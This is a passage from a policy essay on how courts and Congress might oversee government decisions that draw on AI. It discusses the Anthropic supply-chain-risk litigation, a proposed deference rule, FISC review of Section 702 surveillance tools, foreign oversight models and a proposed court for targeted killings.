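Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that the 2018 law targets deception and subversion, and that a company openly enforcing its contract is doing neither. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any supplier willing to enforce limits the Pentagon dislikes could count as a security risk.

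| Issue | What Judge Lin required | What the D.C. Circuit majority accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Any person able to control the product so that it withholds a function, whatever the motive |
| Evidence of danger | Some realistic way for Anthropic to sabotage Claude | Built-in restrictions, past refusals and doubt about future performance |
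| Less intrusive measures | Some sign that officials had considered them | A "clean break", to avoid the delay of examining each use |
| Notice | A chance to respond before the penalty, unless the matter was urgent | A chance to respond afterwards |
| Free speech | Proof that the government would have done the same without Anthropic's criticism | The refusal of a contract term as the real reason |

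The different statutes explain part of this disagreement. Bot Mutiny notes that the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the statutes do not explain the disagreement over free speech, in which the two courts looked at largely the same events and found different causes.

The courts also drew different conclusions from the difficulty of understanding AI. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority thought AI's unpredictability supported the government's fear, while Lin thought it proved little about Anthropic because every supplier's model has the same problem. A court that followed the majority's approach might defer to officials who distrust a model they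 cannot explain. It would be a mistake to extend that deference to officials who trust such a model, because a tool's opacity can justify rejecting it but does not justify believing its output about a person.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had earlier appealed Lin's March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

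These procurement rulings concern when the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, and neither decides whether a person must make military decisions. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could buy another company's model without the two restrictions. Congress would still have to decide whether to forbid the uses those restrictions cover.

### Deference only where an official used judgment

The main argument for deference is that officials have experience and information that judges lack. In *Egan*, the Court deferred to a prediction by people whose job was to assess risk. If an official merely repeats a model's score, nobody with that experience has made a judgment, and the argument for deference disappears. Congress could write this into law:

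> A court shall defer to an agency's judgment in a decision that an AI system contributed to only if records made before the decision show that a responsible official examined evidence other than the system's output, knew how often the system errs in similar cases, addressed the main evidence against the decision, and gave reasons that would support the decision without the output. Otherwise the court shall set the decision aside and order a different official to make a new one.

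Under this rule, an official who wrote only that the model had linked the nurse to a suspect would get no deference from the judge. An official who checked how the nurse knew the suspect would discover that he had been her patient, and would probably clear her. If the official also found that she had sent him money and reasonably concluded that she was a threat, the judge would defer to that conclusion. The judge would not have to decide how dangerous she was in any of these cases.

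The rule would need two exceptions. First, in an emergency, the FBI could keep someone off a plane based on the output alone and complete the review within 72 hours. The second exception would cover tools whose output is more reliable than any reason an official could add, as a good fingerprint match may be. An agency could rely on such an output if independent tests supported it and an official confirmed that the case resembled the tested ones. This exception should cover only narrow factual questions, such as whether two photographs show the same person, and not predictions about what someone will do.

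Existing law makes it hard to find out what an official considered. In 1936, in a dispute over fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". When the case returned in 1941, the Court objected that lawyers had questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had studied the record. Courts have since assumed that officials did their job properly unless there is strong evidence of bad faith. Congress should allow system logs and test results to overcome this assumption, so that judges seldom need to question a senior official in person.

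Courts will rarely hear cases about air strikes, so they would mainly use the rule in cases about watch lists, visas, sanctions and detention. Inspectors general could apply the same test to strikes.

### Would officials just produce paperwork?

Officials could meet this requirement by pasting the same four sentences into every file. In the Anthropic dispute, for example, the law required a finding that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and Hegseth's letter to the company repeated those words almost exactly. Lin found nothing in the record about which measures anyone had considered. If a statute only required officials to certify "independent consideration," they would repeat its wording in the same way.

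Logs of how a decision was reviewed are harder to fake than the reasons given for it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged the claims, and a doctor signed off on every denial. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. The signatures alone would have suggested ordinary medical review, but the timings raised doubts about it.

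A judge could look for patterns across an official's decisions. Suppose tests show the software is wrong in 5% of similar cases, and an official has approved all 200 of its recommendations. On average, ten of those would be wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that there were none would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 25,000, so the official would almost certainly have approved some mistakes. A judge who finds such a pattern should require the agency to prove that the official reviewed the plaintiff's file properly, although the pattern would not prove that the decision about the plaintiff was wrong.

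Language models can write 200 different and convincing sets of reasons in minutes, so an official could ask one to justify whatever the scoring software recommended. The agency should have to record any use of AI in drafting the reasons. It should also give the judge the view the official wrote down before seeing the score, and the results of tests of whether the official catches planted errors. The judge would not defer to an official who caught few of those errors, however good the written reasons looked.

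A determined official could still fake a review by opening every file, waiting ten minutes and writing something plausible. The planted errors would catch some of these officials, and the others would at least have had the evidence on their screens. Sincere officials will also make mistakes, and the rule would protect their decisions if they had considered the evidence and reached a reasonable conclusion. Judges already accept this drawback when no AI is involved.

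The requirement would not overwhelm agencies. Spending twenty minutes on each of the roughly 6,400 matches in the 2025 check of foreign students would have taken about 2,130 hours, or about a week's work for 50 officials. An agency that could not spare the staff could still act on the matches, but it would have to defend those decisions in court without deference.

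## Judges who approve surveillance in secret

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews surveillance before it happens, reads the secret evidence and can refuse permission. No other American court comes as close to checking an AI system before an intelligence agency uses it. But Congress has let the law behind much of the FISC's work expire, and the court's yearly review of the largest programme may end in March 2027.

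### Warrants and yearly programmes

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978. The chief justice chooses its 11 members from serving federal judges. To wiretap a particular person in the United States for intelligence purposes, an agency needs the attorney general's approval and then the court's. The application must identify or describe the target and set out sworn facts. The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In an emergency, the attorney general can start the surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days.

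Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, works differently. Once a year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the court to approve a whole programme. Agencies can then collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate order for each target. They also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners. The judge reviews three sets of rules, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes:

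- Targeting rules are meant to limit collection to foreigners outside the country. A National Security Agency (NSA) analyst must explain in writing why a target is likely to have foreign intelligence.
- Querying rules govern searches of the messages already collected. A search needs an intelligence purpose and a specific factual basis, and it must not retrieve more than necessary. Before searching for an American, FBI staff normally need approval from a supervisor or lawyer.
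- Minimisation rules limit how long agencies keep information about Americans and who may receive it.

If the judge finds the rules deficient, the government must correct them within 30 days or stop. In February 2025 the court rejected the first rules for a new programme on drug trafficking, partly because they did not make clear to staff that information about an American must be necessary for protecting the country, not merely related to it. The court approved the programme in April, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

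The government is usually the only party that appears before the court. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside advisers, called amici curiae, and it normally must do so when a case raises a new or significant legal question. It appointed two for the 2025 review. These advisers argue about the law but do not represent the people under surveillance. Elizabeth Goitein (2026) of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy group, told Congress that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases.

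### Where AI could enter

An agency could use AI to rank foreign email accounts by how likely they are to contain intelligence. The analyst would still write the explanation that the targeting rules require, but might only restate the model's reasons. The court reviews the rules and learns of violations. Its public opinions don't indicate that it tests any model that suggests targets, but they are too heavily redacted to be sure.

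AI-assisted searching makes it harder to decide when an analyst needs approval to search Americans' messages. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot, "Who in the United States has this man been advising?" The analyst has not typed any American's name, but the software must search Americans' messages to answer. If the rules apply only to names that people type, the analyst needs no approval. The Texas Law Review note *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* proposes "human observability" as the first test of whether automated steps in this surveillance are valid. That test would presumably cover whatever the chatbot shows the analyst, but it would do less about the messages that the software reads and leaves out, which could include one that clears someone of suspicion.

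The court already protects human review only at the summary stage. Its 2025 order required the government to report promptly any change to the rule that a human analyst reviews Section 702 information before the NSA distributes it. The government must also report any case in which the NSA skipped that review. The rule is useful but does not specify what the analyst has to read, so someone who checks a summary for style without opening the messages may have complied.

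The public knows little about which of these tools the NSA uses. In April 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union sued for records on the agency's use of AI, as Common Dreams reported.

### A search tool that left no records

The FBI's "advanced filter function" is an example of a problem that the court's review caught late. A user looking at a foreign target's messages could pick a name from a list of people who had been in touch with the target, then read that person's messages. Some of those people could be Americans. Picking a name was legally a new search, which required a reason and a record, but the FBI did not treat it as one.

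Justice Department officials learned of the tool in August 2024, according to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026). In September the court ordered the government to report on whether the tool ran searches. The department concluded in February 2025 that the tool did, and the FBI switched it off. By then the department could not access the data it needed to tell whether past searches had been lawful. The public learned of this in September 2025, when the government released the court's opinion.

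The court kept asking about the tool until the department answered, though it had not discovered the tool itself. It had less success preventing a repeat. On 17 March 2026 it renewed the programme for a year but objected to filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the Justice Department is appealing. Senator Ron Wyden (2026), who has read the secret opinion, told colleagues that it describes "serious abuses".

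Missing records also make the official statistics unreliable. The FBI reported that its searches for Americans rose from 5,518 to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). If staff made other searches through filters that did not count them, the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

Judges can review only what the agencies understand and disclose, and ordinary software errors can last for years. In November 2020 a coding mistake stopped an FBI system from deleting old messages automatically, and the bureau wrongly kept about 72 million items. Staff opened 130,514 of them after the deletion date and passed on information from them 193 times. The court described the error in an opinion in September 2024, almost four years after it began. Similarly, in 2011 the government told the court for the first time about a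 feature of the NSA's internet collection that had been operating since the programme's early days.

### Congress lets Section 702 expire

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and the administration wanted to extend it unchanged for 18 months. Congress extended it for ten days while members argued. On 29 April the House voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal that toughened criminal penalties for abuse and required written explanations for FBI searches, according to ABC News (2026). The bill did not require a warrant to search for Americans. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Senate declined to take up the bill and that both chambers agreed to extend the law for another 45 days. The law expired on 12 June.

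Surveillance continued because the court's March approval is valid until March 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a court order for each target. In November two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, pushed to renew the law before the new Congress arrives, as Sledge reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). The plan was to use the annual defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). It is unclear whether the December compromise text includes the renewal.

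The 2026 debate had produced no law on AI or purchased data by late November. The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would renew Section 702 for four years and ban federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers. The FBI, immigration agencies and the Pentagon can now buy information that they would need a warrant to demand, as a senator complained in the Congressional Record (2026). An AI model could search years of purchased location data for suspicious movements without the court knowing. It is unclear whether the proposed ban would stop the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies from doing this.

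### Adding AI to the court's review

Congress could require the court's approval before an agency uses AI on messages collected under the surveillance law. The agency would have to explain what the tool does with raw messages, what records it keeps and what people check. It would also submit test results, which could include how often the tool mistakes an American for a foreigner. In one quarterly report, the government counted 56 search terms that staff had wrongly recorded as not belonging to Americans, alongside 2,275 FBI searches for Americans, which gives a rough human baseline. Testers could also take 500 messages, add one that clears a suspect, and check whether the tool's summary mentions it.

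The tool should also have to log every search it runs, including those that nobody typed. The court imposed a similar requirement in 2018, when it ruled that the FBI had to record which of its searches were for Americans. An appeals court upheld that part of the ruling the next year.

Reading the logs would be a bigger problem. The 2024 reform law requires the Justice Department to audit every FBI search for an American. At ten minutes each, 7,413 searches take about 1,240 hours. If AI agents ran a million searches a year, the same audit would take about 167,000 hours, a year's full-time work for more than 80 lawyers. The department would have to audit a sample instead, and the court should choose how to draw it. At that volume, even a low error rate would affect many people. In recent reviews of FBI field offices, 0.9% of searches broke the rules. At that rate, a million searches would include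 9,000 improper ones.

Agencies should notify the court when they replace a model, give it a new kind of data or use it in a new language. A tool that works well in Russian may misread slang in Somali. The duty to report changes in human review is a precedent for this. The agency could keep using the old version while the judge considers the new one, so a delay would rarely leave analysts without a tool.

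The court can already appoint amici for technical expertise. In any case about AI, Congress should require it to appoint at least one engineer and give that engineer access to the tool and time to test it. When the court appoints amici in a Section 702 review, it must normally rule within 60 days, which leaves little time for an independent test, so agencies should hand over the software before they file.

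Hearing from an opposing side can change how a court rules. The FISC reviews searches for information about Americans as part of the programme as a whole. In a terrorism case in which the defendant had lawyers, a federal appeals court held in 2019 that such a search might need its own justification under the Fourth Amendment, and a trial judge later ruled that it generally requires a warrant. EFF (2023), a digital rights group, uses the 2019 decision to argue that the FISC does not behave like other courts. One case cannot prove that, but it is a good reason to let amici raise issues the judge has not considered.

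Finally, the court should publish its rulings on AI. The law gives the government 180 days to review significant opinions for release, and for the March 2026 ruling that period ended on 13 September. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that the government is breaking the law by withholding the ruling, and EPIC has sued to obtain it. Congress could help enforce the deadline by suspending approval of an AI tool until the government publishes a redacted opinion, unless the judge grants one short extension.

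If Section 702 is not renewed, these rules will need a new legal basis. Congress should also write them into the part of the law that covers individual warrants, because an AI-drafted warrant application can omit a crucial fact just as easily as an AI summary can.

### Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

Three allies also require independent approval of some intelligence work, but they get technical advice in different ways.

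| Country | Who approves | Technical advice | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FISC judges | Amici, when the court appoints them | Reports on changes to human review at the NSA |
| Britain | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | Permanent Technology Advisory Panel | Published guidance on AI and privacy |
| Netherlands | A minister, then a three-member board (the TIB) | A technical expert sits on the board | Statutory limits on some automated analysis |
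| Canada | A minister, then the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge | Small staff; no technical panel in the statute | Approval of some datasets that agencies keep |

Britain's panel of scientists and engineers advises the commissioners on how technology is changing and how agencies can intrude less on privacy. In 2025 it published an aid for assessing whether an agency's use of AI is proportionate. The panel's chair, Muffy Calder, co-wrote a 2023 study for the Alan Turing Institute that recommended looking at the data a tool uses, the reliability of its results and how far people inspect them. This is more practical guidance than the FISC has published. But the panel only advises, and commissioners also depend on what agencies tell them. In 2023 a British tribunal found that MI5, the domestic intelligence service, had for years broken the rules on storing data while ministers and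 commissioners approved its warrants without knowing this.

On the Dutch board, two experienced judges vote alongside a third member who is in practice a technologist, and a minister cannot overrule them. Dutch law also restricts the automated analysis of metadata from bulk interception when the aim is to identify people. This restriction covers AI systems without having to define AI. The design has been hard to sustain politically. The board's technical member, Bert Hubert, resigned in 2022 over a bill to move some of its checks to a body that supervises operations while they are running. A version of that bill took effect in 2024 for investigations of foreign cyber threats. Supervision during an operation suits software that changes often, but it starts after the intrusion has begun.

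Canada's commissioner decides whether a minister's reasons for an authorisation are reasonable, and has refused to approve parts of some authorisations. The commissioner works from the file the minister saw, so could miss a weak test of a model if it is not in the file. No published ruling by the Canadian commissioner or the Dutch board appears to have depended on the reliability of an AI tool.

The best arrangement for the United States would combine the British and Dutch approaches. A permanent technical staff at the FISC could test tools all year, and an engineer could sit with the judge in AI cases. The engineer could not vote, since only judges can exercise a federal court's power, but the law could require the judge to answer the engineer's written objections.

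### A court for kill lists

After an American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in 2011, several senators, including Dianne Feinstein and Angus King, suggested a similar court for targeted killings, which would review the evidence against a named person before the government could kill them. President Obama said in 2013 that the idea deserved study but raised serious constitutional questions, and Congress never created the court.

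AI strengthens the case for such a court. If software helps put a person on a list, a judge could ask how often the software is wrong and whether anyone checked the link to the suspect. The judge would see the evidence before the strike, when a mistake can still be corrected. People who fear they are on a list can seldom get a judge to examine the evidence in an ordinary lawsuit, partly because of the state secrets privilege.

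Judges would have time to review some targets before a strike. Officials publicly sanctioned al-Aulaqi 14 months before they killed him, which was ample time for a hearing. The court could approve a person's place on the target list and leave the time and method of the strike to commanders. Congress could let the president act first against an imminent threat and file the evidence within seven days, as with emergency wiretaps. Filing after a strike could not save the person killed, but it would stop officials from inventing their reasons later.

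The constitutional objection is more serious. Federal courts normally decide disputes between opposing parties. Warrants are a long-standing exception, but there is no similar tradition of judges approving killings. The president could also argue that a judge's veto over an enemy target interferes with military command. Congress would have its strongest case if the law covered only American citizens, who have a constitutional right to due process wherever they are, and only strikes away from active battlefields. A law that narrow would have covered al-Aulaqi, but it would not help the relatives of a Yemeni taxi driver.

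James Robertson, a former FISC judge, argued in 2013 that approving killings in advance is not a judge's job. Jeh Johnson, formerly the Pentagon's top lawyer, expected judges to dislike issuing death warrants on secret evidence from only one side. A court that nearly always agreed would also make killings look more legitimate than they were. The FISC rejected only 11 of about 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012, but that figure understates its influence. Its presiding judge reported in 2013 that about a quarter of applications over three months had changed substantially during review.

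One-sided hearings are the hardest problem to fix. In 2016 and 2017, FISC judges approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors or omissions in them. The judges could not have known about facts the FBI left out. A targeting court would therefore need a lawyer with a security clearance to argue for the target in every case, although that lawyer still could not ask the target for an innocent explanation. The court would also need an engineer who can rerun the software and search for evidence it ignored.

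Even a well-designed court would cover few of the decisions in which the military uses AI. It would not review attacks on buildings or signature strikes on unidentified people. It also could not keep up with a major war, because at 1,000 targets a day, each of 11 judges would have about 91 to decide. Congress could start with a narrow version of the court that covers only American citizens, and use testing and inspection for the software that selects other targets.
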